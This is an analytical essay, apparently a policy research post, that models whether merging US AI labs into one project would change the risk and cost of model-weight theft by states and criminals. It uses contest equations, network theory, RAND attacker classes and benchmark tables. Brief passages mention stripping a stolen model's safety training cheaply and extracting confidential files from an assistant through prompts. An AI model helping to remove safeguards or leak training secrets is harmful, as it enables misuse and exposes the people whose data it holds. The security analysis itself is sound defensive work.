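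The average is only 11% for the busiest airports by departures in the same ten areas, because Chicago's O'Hare is not so far ahead of Los Angeles. For ten hypothetical targets of nearly equal value, it is 2.5%, because if one is guarded, the attacker moves to another for almost the same gain.

Three labs with similar models are like targets of nearly equal value. Fully protecting one does little good if a thief can steal from another. Even if the models differ in value, the government might guard the wrong lab. Bier and Gutfraind give an example in which the defender guards the busiest airports, but the attacker chooses airports by the population of the city. Guarding O'Hare then prevents no losses, because the attacker would have chosen Los Angeles anyway, and average defensibility falls from 11% to about 5%. With a single project, the government would not have to guess which lab a thief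 wanted most.

The calculations assume that an attack on a guarded target never succeeds, which Bier and Gutfraind describe as a simplification. This leaves out the case that worries people who call a merged project a single point of failure. If the project loses its model 25% of the time, as in the contest example, and would always lose it without a defence, its defensibility is 75%. That is still higher than in any of the three data sets, but the thief gets everything a quarter of the time.

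Highly defensible targets can also suffer high losses. In the three data sets, a single attack with no defence in place would destroy 57% of the value in the cities, 19% in the airports and 11% in the invented targets. The invented targets were the hardest to defend but would lose the least from one attack. A merger would raise defensibility partly by putting more at stake in one place, so defensibility alone doesn't show whether a merger is worthwhile.

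### Guarding the centre of a network

A merged project would still have many teams, servers and sites, and someone would have to decide how to connect them. *Attack, Defense and Contagion in Networks* (Goyal and Vigier, 2014) models a designer who lays out and defends a network, and an adversary whose successful attacks can spread along its links. In a wide variety of circumstances, the best layout is a star, in which every outer node connects only to the centre and only the centre is defended.

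*Conflict and Networks* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Vigier, 2015) compares a star network with one that has two linked hubs. In an example with 12 nodes and equally strong attack and defence, the star's attacker captures four unprotected outer nodes, then fights for the centre and wins half the time. The network's designer keeps eight nodes if the attacker loses that fight and none if the attacker wins.

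With two hubs, each has half of the defence and half of the outer nodes. The attacker fights for both hubs at once. Half the time it captures only one, then attacks the other again with its surviving forces. Overall, the designer loses the whole network 50% of the time, keeps four nodes 25% of the time and keeps eight nodes 25% of the time. Splitting the defence leaves a total loss just as likely and adds the possibility of a partial one. If a network's value is the square of its size, the star is worth 32 on average and the two-hub network 20.

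The example assumes that attackers keep their strength after a victory and carry it along the network's links, roughly as an intruder can with a stolen administrator password. It also assumes that value rises faster than the number of nodes. Most importantly, the theorem behind it compares only networks whose parts are all connected, while rival labs have no internal links between them for an intruder to follow. Goyal and Vigier also describe conditions in which several hubs or separate parts do better. Their result is more useful for designing a merged project than for deciding whether to merge.

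*Network Design and Defence* (Dziubiński and Goyal, 2012) considers attacks that do not spread, on a network whose designer only needs the surviving nodes to stay connected. If defences never fail and are cheap enough, the best design is a star with one guarded centre. But suppose an attack on a guarded node succeeds with probability π. The star then survives with probability 1 − π, while a network with two guarded hubs, each linked to all the outer nodes, survives with probability 1 − π². When π is 20%, the star has an 80% chance of surviving and the two-hub network has a 96% chance.

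But if both hubs held the weights, an attacker who tried both would have a 36% chance of getting a copy, compared with 20% for one hub. Adding the second hub would cut the risk of an outage from 20% to 4% but nearly double the risk of theft.

A guarded centre also makes work slower. Stupak (2023), in *Secure and efficient networks*, values each node by its number of links. The star, in which every other node links only to a central one, is the most secure connected network but also the least efficient, and in most circumstances it does not give the defender the best overall result. With ten nodes and enough defence for one of them, under Stupak's rules the star is worth about 17 units after expected losses and a fully linked network about 82, before the cost of the links. Each link adds 2 units of value, and the star beats the fully linked network only if a link costs more than about 1.8.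 When defences are scarce, the best layout is often a compromise with a fully connected core and a sparsely connected edge.

In an AI project, a star would let researchers reach the weights and one another's code only through one heavily guarded gateway. A government that had merged the labs to move faster would probably find that too slow. It might well choose something closer to Stupak's compromise and give up some of the protection the merger made possible.

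### What can labs actually pool?

Real defences consist of people, equipment, software and information, but the contest model treats them as interchangeable units. In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to have more to spend on security than any one of the separate labs, and probably to get the government's best protection. They conclude that, all else being equal, its security would be stronger.

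Specialists are the clearest case for pooling, because their working hours cannot be copied. Keeping one post filled day and night takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks. Nine people who could recognise a top-tier state intrusion could fill two posts if they worked together, but if they were divided equally among three labs, no lab could fill even one. This advantage depends on the specialists staying after the merger and on the merged project having few enough systems for two posts to cover. A single team may also overlook a flaw that one of three teams with different habits might have noticed and warned the others about.

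Fixed costs are another reason to merge, but only those that each organisation pays once. A merged project needs one vetting office and one set of security rules, but it still has to pay for guards and locked server rooms at every data centre, as the separate labs did. Labs can avoid much of the cost of duplicate design work without merging if they are willing to share designs. For example, once engineers have designed hardware that limits how fast data can leave a storage system, a second lab can buy the same hardware without paying to design it again.

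Government intelligence is also easy to share in principle. If an agency learns that a foreign service has recruited an engineer at a supplier, it can warn three labs with little more effort than warning one. In practice it may hesitate, because every person who hears the warning could reveal how the agency got it. A single project with cleared staff and secure rooms would be easier to brief than three companies with different owners. Government attention is limited too, as Forethought observes in discussing how closely AI projects would work with the state. An agency could lend its best people to one project more easily than to three.

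How much a merger adds therefore depends on what kind of help the government can offer. If it could protect several labs as fully as one, which Hadshar and Davidson consider possible, the 27% from the contest example would apply. If its help were mostly the time of a few experts, the labs would have to share it, and the figure would be closer to 58%.

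## Would a single project attract larger attacks?

In the contest example, the attacker had three units of effort whether or not the labs merged, and merging cut the chance of a theft from 58% to 25%. In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson doubt that an attacker's effort would stay the same, but they cannot tell whether heavier attacks would outweigh the better security.

An attacker might try harder against a merged project for at least four reasons. The most obvious is that the project might have a better model. If three equally equipped labs pooled their chips, they could train with three times as much computing power as each could alone, which is equivalent to about a year of algorithmic progress at the 2012–2023 rate. For a rival whose own models are six months behind, a theft would then save about 18 months of work instead of six. Pooling might well add less. Hadshar and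 Davidson note that bureaucracy and less innovation could slow the project, and that China might merge its own labs in response.

A merger would also let attackers stop dividing their effort. One commenter on Forethought's note imagined a thief with a 50% chance against a single project and a 33% chance against each of three labs, which gives a 70% chance of succeeding against at least one of the three. In the contest model, a 33% chance takes half as much effort as a 50% chance against the same defence, so this thief puts one and a half times as much effort into the three labs as into the single project. The example may still be realistic, because an exploit that works against one lab may work against the next with little extra effort. A merger frees only the effort that attackers cannot reuse, such as the months a spy spends befriending one researcher.

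Putting everything into one project would also signal how important Washington considers AI, and Chinese leaders who had doubted its importance might decide that they had underestimated it. American officials have already sent part of this signal by talking about a new Manhattan Project.

The last reason is fear of losing the race. The forum post *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* points out that losing is less bad for a country that can steal the winner's weights. Better security takes that option away. The post is about the incentive to build AI faster, but the same fear could lead a government to spend more on espionage, if its spies still had some chance of success.

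Attacks might also come earlier, which would leave the project less time to prepare. Suppose it needs three years to finish its defences, and a serious attacker has a 20% chance of success in each of those years and 5% in each year afterwards. By the end of the fifth year, an attacker who starts in the third year has a 28% chance of having succeeded, compared with 54% for one who starts in the first year.

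calebp, who had also questioned the note's point about growth, replied that early thefts would do little harm, because the models would not yet be dangerous or able to automate AI research. Hadshar agreed that the models would be weaker, but was not confident that strong security would be in place before they became dangerous, with or without a merger. An intruder who got in early might also stay hidden until there was something better to steal.

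### Incentive or motivation?

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments that Hadshar and Davidson were comparing the two arrangements at the same date, when the merged project would have the more capable model. He thought they should compare them at the same level of capability, because most of the risks depend on what a model can do. At a given level of capability, he argued, thieves have the same incentive to steal a model whoever owns it, so theft becomes less likely if a merged project guards it better. If merging also brings powerful models sooner, that is a separate effect.

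Under Shah's comparison, a better model is no longer a reason to expect larger attacks, but timing matters more. Defences take time to build, and a project that reaches a given capability a year sooner has had a year less to prepare. Its security at that point could therefore be worse than we would expect from the comparison.

Davidson answered that China would be alarmed to see the US government pooling all its resources to build AGI as soon as possible, and would then try much harder to steal the weights than if private companies had developed the same capabilities. Shah found this plausible but thought it could mean either that China would treat the American decision as evidence that AI was important, or that it would want to compete with the US government for the sake of competing. Neither reason seemed to him to appeal to China's rational self-interest, so he suggested that the note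 say "motivation" instead of "incentive", and Hadshar made the change.

Hadshar also accepted that the original reasoning was probably somewhat confused, but still tentatively thought China would want the weights more if they belonged to a central project, even if the model were no more capable. In Hadshar's view, a central project would give China more reason to believe that AGI was the one thing that mattered and that the US was trying to dominate.

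The reworded claim may be weaker than it needs to be. The US government knows more about American models than China does, so if the US committed everything to them, Chinese leaders who were unsure what AI was worth could rationally raise their estimate. Wanting to avoid domination is also self-interested. In both cases, China would value stealing the same model more.

The exchange did not settle how large this effect would be, or whether merging would speed up AI development. Shah guessed that it would, while another commenter thought a central project could more easily pause to investigate a warning sign. Shah also suggested that China's reaction might depend on whether the merger was meant to make AI safe or to beat China. Hadshar agreed, but thought a merger to beat China was much more likely.

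### How much more effort would cancel the gain?

Suppose the attacker has a fixed budget, and the budget goes up after the merger. Against the original 3 units of attack, the three labs all keep their models 42.2% of the time. A single project with 9 units of defence does equally well when

9 / (9 + a) = 0.422

which gives a = 12.3. The attacker must therefore put about four times as much effort into the merged project as it put into all three labs together. With any smaller increase, the merger still lowers the chance of a theft.

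To keep that chance at 25% against 12.3 units of attack, the project would need 37 units of defence, also about four times as many as before. A government that expected a merger to provoke heavier attacks could plan for this, though it would have to find the specialists as well as the money.

### An attacker who chooses the budget

An attacker may also decide how much to spend by considering what a theft is worth. Let V be the value of a successful theft, measured in the same units as effort. Against one project with d units of defence, the expected profit from a units of attack is

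V × a / (d + a) − a

An extra unit of attack costs 1 and adds Vd / (d + a)² to the expected winnings. The attacker does best to keep adding effort until these are equal, which happens when

a = √(Vd) − d

If V is no larger than d, the attacker's best budget is zero. With V = 12 and d = 9, the best budget is 1.4 units, and the attacker succeeds 13% of the time.

Against three labs with 3 units of defence each, an attacker who needs only one model does best to put the same effort, x, into each lab. The expected profit is

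V × (1 − (3 / (3 + x))³) − 3x

and it is highest when (3 + x)⁴ = 27V. With V = 12 again, x is 1.24, so the attacker spends 3.7 units in total and gets a model 65% of the time. Its expected profit is 4.0 units, compared with 0.2 from attacking the single project.

On these assumptions, merging makes the attack smaller as well as less likely to succeed. The prize would have to grow sixfold, from 12 to 72, to bring the risk back to 65%, and the attacker would then spend 16.5 units. If the merged project's model were three times as valuable to the thief as one of the old labs' models, the chance of a theft would be 50%.

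The table shows what happens at other values of the prize, assuming that a merger does not change it.

| Value of a theft | Attack on three labs | Chance of a theft | Attack on one project | Chance of a theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.8 | 56% | 0 | 0% |
| 12 | 3.7 | 65% | 1.4 | 13% |
| 27 | 6.6 | 81% | 6.6 | 42% |
| 72 | 10.9 | 91% | 16.5 | 65% |
| 1,200 | 31 | 99% | 95 | 91% |

The single project draws a smaller attack than the three labs when the prize is below 27, three times the total defence. Above 27 it draws a larger one, even though the prize is the same for both arrangements and no one has sent a signal. A strong defence discourages attackers who have little to gain, but those with a lot to gain respond by spending more. The single project is still safer in every row, which supports Shah's argument where the prize really is the same.

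The signal could raise the value of a theft sixfold, but only if it greatly changed how likely China's leaders thought AI was to be decisive. Suppose a theft is worth 102 units to China if AI proves decisive and 2 units if it does not. If China's leaders think there is a 10% chance that AI is decisive, the expected value is 12. The merger would have to convince them that the chance was 70% to raise that to 72. If they already think the chance is 50%, the expected value is 52, and even certainty would not quite double it. A merger would therefore provoke the largest increase in attacks from a government that had not yet taken AI very seriously.

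### How much depends on the assumptions?

The fourfold and sixfold results both depend on the assumptions that the separate labs must divide their defences and that a thief would be satisfied with any of their models. The table shows the effect of changing these assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Effort that cancels the gain (originally 3) | Prize that cancels the gain (originally 12) |
|---|---|---|
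| Three labs divide 9 units equally | 12.3 | 72 |
| Only one lab's model is worth stealing | 9 | 36 |
| Merging wastes half the defence | 6.2 | 36 |
| Every lab can have a free copy of all 9 units | 3.3 | 13.9 |

If labs can copy their defences, a 12% rise in effort or a 15% rise in the prize is enough to cancel the gain from merging. Hadshar, in the comments on Forethought's note, expected that the US government could give two to five projects SL4 and maybe SL5 protection. If that is right, the last row is the most realistic, and even a mild reaction from China could make the merged project more likely to lose its weights than the separate labs.

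The sixfold result is also misleading for a state that cares little about money. In the model, such an attacker has a very large V. The prize would have to grow by a factor of √(3V) to cancel the gain from merging three labs, which is 60 times when V = 1,200. But even before the prize grows, the merged project loses its model 91% of the time, so the large factor means only that the three labs were worse off, at 99%.

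A leading state is more likely to run short of exceptional people than of money. According to RAND, Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. The 1,000 people in an OC5 operation would be less than 1% of that workforce, but few hackers can have the expertise it requires. A state that uses those experts to attack an AI project gives up whatever else they could have stolen. If a state has a fixed number of such people, the fourfold result is the better guide, and we would need to know how many it would move from other targets after a merger.

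### Weaker thieves and leading states

Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to do more against weaker thieves than against China, so they think its main security benefit might be limiting proliferation, the spread of dangerous models to many actors.

calebp could not see why harder theft would not discourage China too. Hadshar replied that it would, other things being equal. However, China is more competent than other thieves, so the same increase in difficulty would discourage it less. It also wants the weights more to begin with, and a merger could strengthen that desire by intensifying the race.

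The contest model supports this conclusion. After the merger, an attacker who values a theft at 9 units gives up, while one who values it at 1,200 still succeeds 91% of the time.

RAND's classes of attacker show where the fourfold margin might fail. The maximum budget rises at least tenfold from each class to the next, so if effort grows even roughly in proportion to money, an attacker who moves up one class easily exceeds the margin. A leading state can move up by using one of its few OC5 operations instead of one of its many OC4 ones, but a crime syndicate at OC3 can't move up just because a merger has made the target more attractive.

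Suppose a state would attack three labs with 3 units of effort and a merged project with 30. Merging would then raise the chance of theft from 58% to 77%. But if the state would use 30 units in either case, merging would lower the chance from 99% to 77%. Whether a merger would help against China therefore depends on how hard China would try if the labs stayed separate.

Some forecasters think China would try very hard anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that China would quite plausibly steal the weights from an American company, and would of course devote lots of resources to trying. Aschenbrenner expects the same. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) argues that a successful Manhattan Project for AI would give America's rivals reason to consider nearly any effort justified, but adds that today's companies also face increasingly well-resourced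 theft attempts. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study of weights, told the magazine that a project needs SL5 protection only if it must keep out a highly capable adversary with its own AI project. A government that merged the labs to beat China would make it fairly obvious that its project met that condition.

None of this shows how much of its top-tier capacity China already uses against the labs, and its intelligence services have good reason to hide it. If it has used none so far, a merger could lead it to start.

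An operation of this kind would attack in several ways at once. According to AI Frontiers, hackers might probe the network while recruiters approach staff at every level, others tamper with hardware before delivery, and specialists try to learn about the models from the building's power use and electromagnetic emissions. A single login system would help against only some of these attacks.

Protection against weaker thieves is also easier to check. RAND judged that eight of its 38 ways of getting at weights were feasible for attackers in its top two classes, OC4 or OC5, but probably infeasible for anyone weaker. A project that only had to stop syndicates could ignore those eight. The experts RAND consulted also agreed much more about what weaker attackers could do than about what the top two classes could do, so a government could be more confident that it had kept syndicates out than that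 it had stopped a leading state.

States also differ in how much they can spend on attacks. RAND cites estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, so an OC5 operation at the full $1 billion would exceed its annual cyber budget. The US Defense Department, by comparison, allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020. A merger might well stop an attack by North Korea but not one by China.

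A project that could stop everyone except the leading states would still be exposed to a large share of serious attackers, if British infrastructure is any guide. Richard Horne, who runs Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said it had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026. About 75% were probably linked to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Horne named Russia, China and Iran among the hostile states, but the figure does not show how many of the incidents came from the most capable of them.

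Weaker actors could also get a model through a leak from a state that stole it. If a leading state has a 77% chance of stealing the model, and a stolen model has a 20% chance of leaking, weaker actors have a 15% chance of getting it this way, however well the project keeps them out. The reduction in proliferation therefore depends partly on preventing theft by leading states.

### Cheaper attacks run by AI

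AI is making attacks cheaper for everyone, which could weaken a merger's advantage against less capable thieves. In November 2026 the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* warned about "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents carry out much of an attack. These tools were originally designed to test an organisation's own defences. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers had become faster and more persistent and could work at a larger scale. Their costs had also fallen, largely because they could combine the frameworks with cheap open models or buy access to commercial models from illegal resellers.

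In the contest model, halving the cost of each unit of attack has the same effect on the chance of a theft as doubling the prize. With a prize of 12, halving the cost raises the chance from 13% to 39% for the merged project and from 65% to 79% for the three labs. If the cost falls to a sixth of its original level, the chance is 65% for the merged project and 91% for the three labs. The merged project remains safer, but its advantage shrinks from 51 percentage points to 26.

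Lower attack costs also bring back attackers who had given up. A thief who values the model at 9 units has no reason to attack the merged project at the original cost. If the cost halves, the attack becomes worthwhile and succeeds 29% of the time. The project therefore has to keep strengthening its defenses as attacks get cheaper to keep weaker thieves out.

The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that the agents' tools offered no capability that a typical attacker would not otherwise have, so its findings do not show that amateurs can now do what leading states do. A lab that already keeps out experienced professionals should be able to withstand most attacks like these. In an earlier assessment looking ahead to 2027, the NCSC expected that in the near term only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations, while most other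 groups would adapt commercial and open models. If that is still true, AI may strengthen both leading states and weaker thieves. In December the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that progress in frontier models was changing the risks for every organisation, so the reassurance from November may not last long.

Defenders can use AI too. According to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Horne said in early November that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. If AI halves the cost of attack and doubles what each unit of defence achieves, the merged project's risk goes back to 13% and the three labs' to 65%. The danger is greatest when attackers adopt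 the tools faster than defenders, and a merged project might be slow to update its systems if it was still joining three networks.

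## What would one successful theft cost?

The contest model has so far treated every theft as equally bad. But a thief who broke into a merged project could steal more than any separate lab holds, and the larger loss could outweigh the better odds of keeping thieves out.

The thief would get the better model that the labs' pooled chips had made possible, and could also find every lab's algorithmic insights in one organisation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some insights are in certain respects worth more than any single model. One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it further. A rival that had learned the technique before its publication could have improved every language model it trained afterwards. Records of failed experiments are valuable too, because they help a rival avoid repeating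 them.

Plans for future models would be in the same place. A spy who reads one lab's plans today learns which approaches one company is pursuing, whereas a merged project's plans would show which approaches the whole American effort was pursuing and which it had dropped.

Other losses would follow a theft from any leading lab. The thief could remove the model's safeguards. Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, said in the 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that its researchers had stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Ladish also expected anyone willing to steal a model to be less careful with it than its developer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, but Fable, which anyone can use, has added protections against misuse in cybersecurity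 and biology. Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos, but a thief who had the weights could use it without applying.

The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* adds that China could use a stolen model in military and cyber operations, to speed up its own AI research, and to undercut American companies with cheaper copies.

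### How alike are the labs?

A successful theft from a merged project would take more than a theft from one lab today, and how much more depends on how far the labs' work overlaps. If their models are nearly the same, a thief who robs one lab already gets most of what the frontier labs have, and a merged project would add only what the labs produced by pooling their work. If each lab is strong where the others are weak, a thief today has to rob several labs to get what they could take in one theft from a merged project.

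The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point equals a little less than a month of progress. The table shows several developers' best models in early August 2026.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
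| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 6.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 7.0 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 7.4 |

On overall score, Moonshot would have gained about four months by stealing Anthropic's or OpenAI's best released model, and nothing by stealing xAI's.

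These positions change quickly. By late October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) had Google's Gemini 4 Argon level with Claude Fable 5.1. In November, it reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) ranks these two models at the top of the index, though Astra was three points behind on a rival index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*).

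A thief who took either of the top two models in November would have had the best released model or one very close to it. A thief who could get only the previous record-holder would have been about four months behind, given a five-point gap and progress of 14 points a year.

The scores are imprecise. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is wider than the five-point gap. Overall scores also hide differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, against 167 for Claude Fable 5.1. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall but found it poor at software engineering. A thief who wanted the best model in every field would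 still need to steal from more than one lab.

Similar scores also don't prove that the labs use similar methods. Suppose three labs have ten secrets each. If eight are common to all three and the rest are unique to each lab, a merged project has 14 different secrets, and a spy in one of today's labs already gets 71% of them. If only two are common, the merged project has 26 and the spy gets 38%. Outsiders can compare released models, but they can't count secrets or test the unreleased models that The Cipher Brief describes as the real prize, so the labs may be less alike than their released models suggest.

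### Combining chance and cost

Suppose a theft costs the defender exactly what it is worth to the thief. In the earlier example, where the prize was 12 and the attacker chose its own budget, the chance of a theft from three labs was 65%. The expected loss, which is the chance multiplied by the cost, is

0.646 × 12 = 7.8

This counts only one theft, because the example assumes that a second lab's model would add nothing.

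Against a single project with 9 units of defence, the attacker's chance of success is 1 − 3/√V, where V is the prize. The expected loss is therefore

V − 3√V

which reaches 7.8 when V is about 21.7, or 1.8 times the original prize.

| Arrangement | Prize | Attack | Chance of a theft | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs | 12 | 3.7 | 65% | 7.8 |
| One project | 12 | 1.4 | 13% | 1.6 |
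| One project | 21.7 | 5.0 | 36% | 7.8 |
| One project | 36 | 9.0 | 50% | 18 |
| One project | 72 | 16.5 | 65% | 46.5 |

The prize has to grow sixfold before a theft is as likely as it was with three labs, but only 1.8-fold before the expected loss is as large. This is because a bigger prize makes a theft more likely, by drawing a heavier attack, and also increases the loss from each theft.

If merging makes the prize between 1.8 and six times as large, a theft becomes less likely, as supporters of merging say, but the expected loss rises, as critics fear. If the prize triples, for example, the chance of a theft falls from 65% to 50%, while the expected loss rises from 7.8 to 18.

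The 1.8 figure depends on the same assumptions as the earlier results. It falls to 1.6 if only one lab's model is worth stealing, to 1.4 if merging wastes half the defence, and to 1.1 if every lab can have a free copy of all nine units.

A merged project can lose more to theft on average and still keep a larger lead. Hadshar and Davidson point out in their note for Forethought that better security effectively lengthens America's lead, because the lead needs less discounting for possible theft. Suppose the separate labs are six months ahead of China, a merged project would be 18 months ahead, and a theft wipes out the whole lead. With the chances of theft given above, 65% for the labs and 50% for the project, the labs keep about two months on average and the project keeps nine. The merger therefore looks good if the goal is to stay ahead, but worse if the goal is to limit how powerful a model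 a thief could get.

The damage can also be much larger than the thief's gain. A criminal group might value a model at 9 units and cause 900 units of harm with it. It would have a 56% chance of success against the three labs, for an expected loss of about 500, but would not find the merged project worth attacking. With such groups, keeping them out matters far more than the increase in what they could steal.

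### When the worst outcome matters most

A 50% chance of losing everything has the same expected loss as a certain loss of half. A government might still consider the first worse, because it could recover from a partial loss but perhaps not from a total one.

The difference is clearest if the labs have no secrets in common. Suppose each of three labs holds secrets worth 12 and has 3 units of defence, while the merged project holds secrets worth 36 and has 9 units of defence. The attacker's best budget is 3 units against each lab or 9 against the project, and each attack then has a 50% chance of success. The expected loss is 18 under both arrangements, but one successful theft loses 12 if the labs are separate and 36 if they have merged.

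| Amount stolen | Three labs | One project |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5% | 50% |
| One lab's secrets | 37.5% | – |
| Two labs' secrets | 37.5% | – |
| Everything | 12.5% | 50% |

With three labs, some theft is almost certain, but a total loss is a quarter as likely as with a single project. Suppose a government thinks that losing twice as much is four times as bad. The expected harm is then 648 for the single project and 432 for the three labs, so merging raises it by half. In the previous example, where the labs' models were interchangeable, the prize had to grow 1.8-fold to cancel the benefit of merging. Under this assumption, growth of about 1.5-fold is enough. Someone who considered only the worst possible result, however unlikely, would reject any merger that raised the prize at all.

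This assumes that the labs fail independently. If a shared weakness made them all fail together, the chance of losing everything would be 50% whether or not they consolidated.

If a single frontier model is enough for a terrorist group to build a biological weapon, the worst case might be any theft at all, rather than the loss of everything. The chance of at least one theft is 87.5% with three labs and 50% with one project, so a very cautious government could prefer to merge the labs.

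### How long would the damage last?

Stolen weights lose much of their value as better models appear. Mantell and Stewart report that in October the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was about as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a thief who steals a model for its hacking ability gets a head start of about half a year over people who wait for an open-weight equivalent. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also cites research showing that the cost of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than for any other transformative technology.

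Ageing would give a merged project less protection if it had a longer lead. Suppose the thief's own models improve as fast as the frontier. A stolen model that is six months ahead today will be three months ahead in three months' time and level in six. Adding up the advantage over that period gives the area of a triangle:

½ × 6 × 6 = 18

With an 18-month lead the area is 162, nine times as large as with a six-month lead, because the model starts further ahead and stays ahead for longer. By this measure, the prize rises 1.8-fold when the lead grows from six months to about eight. If the prize is instead proportional to the months saved, the lead has to reach almost 11 months for the same rise.

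A thief also needs chips to run a stolen model. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage's essay on protecting AI systems, notes that most AI hardware runs models instead of training them. A country short of chips could therefore use a stolen model for its spies and weapons designers, but might struggle to offer it to a billion people.

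Chip shortages are not a firm limit, though. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. The Cipher Brief warns that Chinese developers could distil a stolen model into smaller ones that need less hardware, as DeepSeek has done with its own R1 model.

The chip gap would also limit the damage from stolen insights. If China stole all of a merged project's methods, both countries would know the same things, but the United States would still have about seven times China's computing capacity. At the 2012–2023 rate of algorithmic progress, that advantage equals almost two years of progress. Any one project would have a smaller advantage because it would not control every American chip.

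A company can change a stolen password, but it cannot recall stolen model weights. The copy keeps working after the company retires the original, and the thief can copy it again. It may also remain dangerous as it ages, because a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so when better models exist, unless defences have improved in the meantime.

### Would an untouched lab preserve the lead?

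One argument for keeping several labs is that if a thief robs one, the others' secrets are still safe. In the contest example with interchangeable labs, at least one lab would avoid theft in 96% of the cases where a theft occurred, assuming the labs' defenses fail independently.

An untouched lab keeps an immediate lead over the thief only if its model is better than the stolen one. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were level, so a thief who robbed either company would have caught up with both. If the thief had robbed the previous record-holder instead, the leaders would still have been about four months ahead, by November's figures.

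A merged project that lost only its weights would still have its own copy and its researchers, so it could move ahead again with its next model, as an untouched lab could. The main difference between merged and separate labs is in how many insights a spy could steal at once. Suppose three labs have ten insights each. If they have eight in common, a spy who robs one lab lacks only two of the insights at each of the others. If they have two in common, the spy lacks eight at each. Untouched labs are therefore a useful reserve when their methods differ, which is also when a merger would put the most extra knowledge at risk.

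### Compartments and their price

A merged project could reduce the cost of a breach by compartmentalising its work, so that no person or system can reach all of it. Suppose it has secrets worth 36, and the attacker has a 50% chance of getting them. It now divides them into four compartments worth 9 each. An intruder who gets into one has a 30% chance of also getting into each of the others. The average cost of a breach is

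9 + 3 × 0.3 × 9 = 17.1

and if the attacker changed nothing, the expected loss would fall from 18 to about 8.6. But with less to gain, the attacker would also cut its budget from 9 units to 3.4, which lowers its chance of success to 27%. The expected loss is then 4.7, and the chance of losing everything is less than 1%.

With the prize tripled to 36, the merged project now has a lower expected loss than the 7.8 the three labs had when the prize was 12. But the labs could use compartments too. If these cut the average loss per breach by the same proportion, from 12 to 5.7, the labs' expected loss would fall to about 2.2.

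Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an imaginary AI company to illustrate how compartments work. A researcher who chooses training data wants to know how a secret training recipe depends on the data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2 on the scale for protecting insights, the researcher gets only a summary. At level 3, each compartment has a codeword and the company logs what passes between them. At level 4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who takes over every server in the researcher's compartment can't read the recipe.

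At level 5, the teams work in separate secure buildings and use different suppliers. The researcher does not know who works on the recipe, and two people carry the summary across on a storage device. A spy who wants everything would need a separate operation against each compartment.

Dividing work into compartments protects insights better than it protects finished models. A thief who copies a complete set of weights has the model, however carefully its developers divided the work. The weights can also reveal some of the methods used to develop the model, so one theft may expose secrets from several compartments.

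AI assistants could also undo the divisions between compartments. An outsider with the right prompts could extract confidential files from a model trained on them, according to Fortune (2026), which describes a hypothetical intelligence agency where every analyst's assistant knows all of the agency's secrets. A project could train a separate assistant for each compartment, but each would know less and probably be less useful.

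The main drawback of dividing up information is slower research. Brundage points out that it puts fewer "eyeballs" on each problem, and that AI research depends on conversation and access. Level 5 would be especially disruptive because it bars staff from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several fields. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that strong measures were expensive and necessary for high security, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the cost.

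If compartments slow research by 20%, a project loses about 2.4 months of progress a year. Suppose it has a six-month lead and, without compartments, a 50% chance each year of losing all of it to theft. The expected loss from theft is three months a year, so even perfect compartments would save only about 0.6 months a year on net. With an 18-month lead, the expected loss is nine months, and the same slowdown is much easier to justify.

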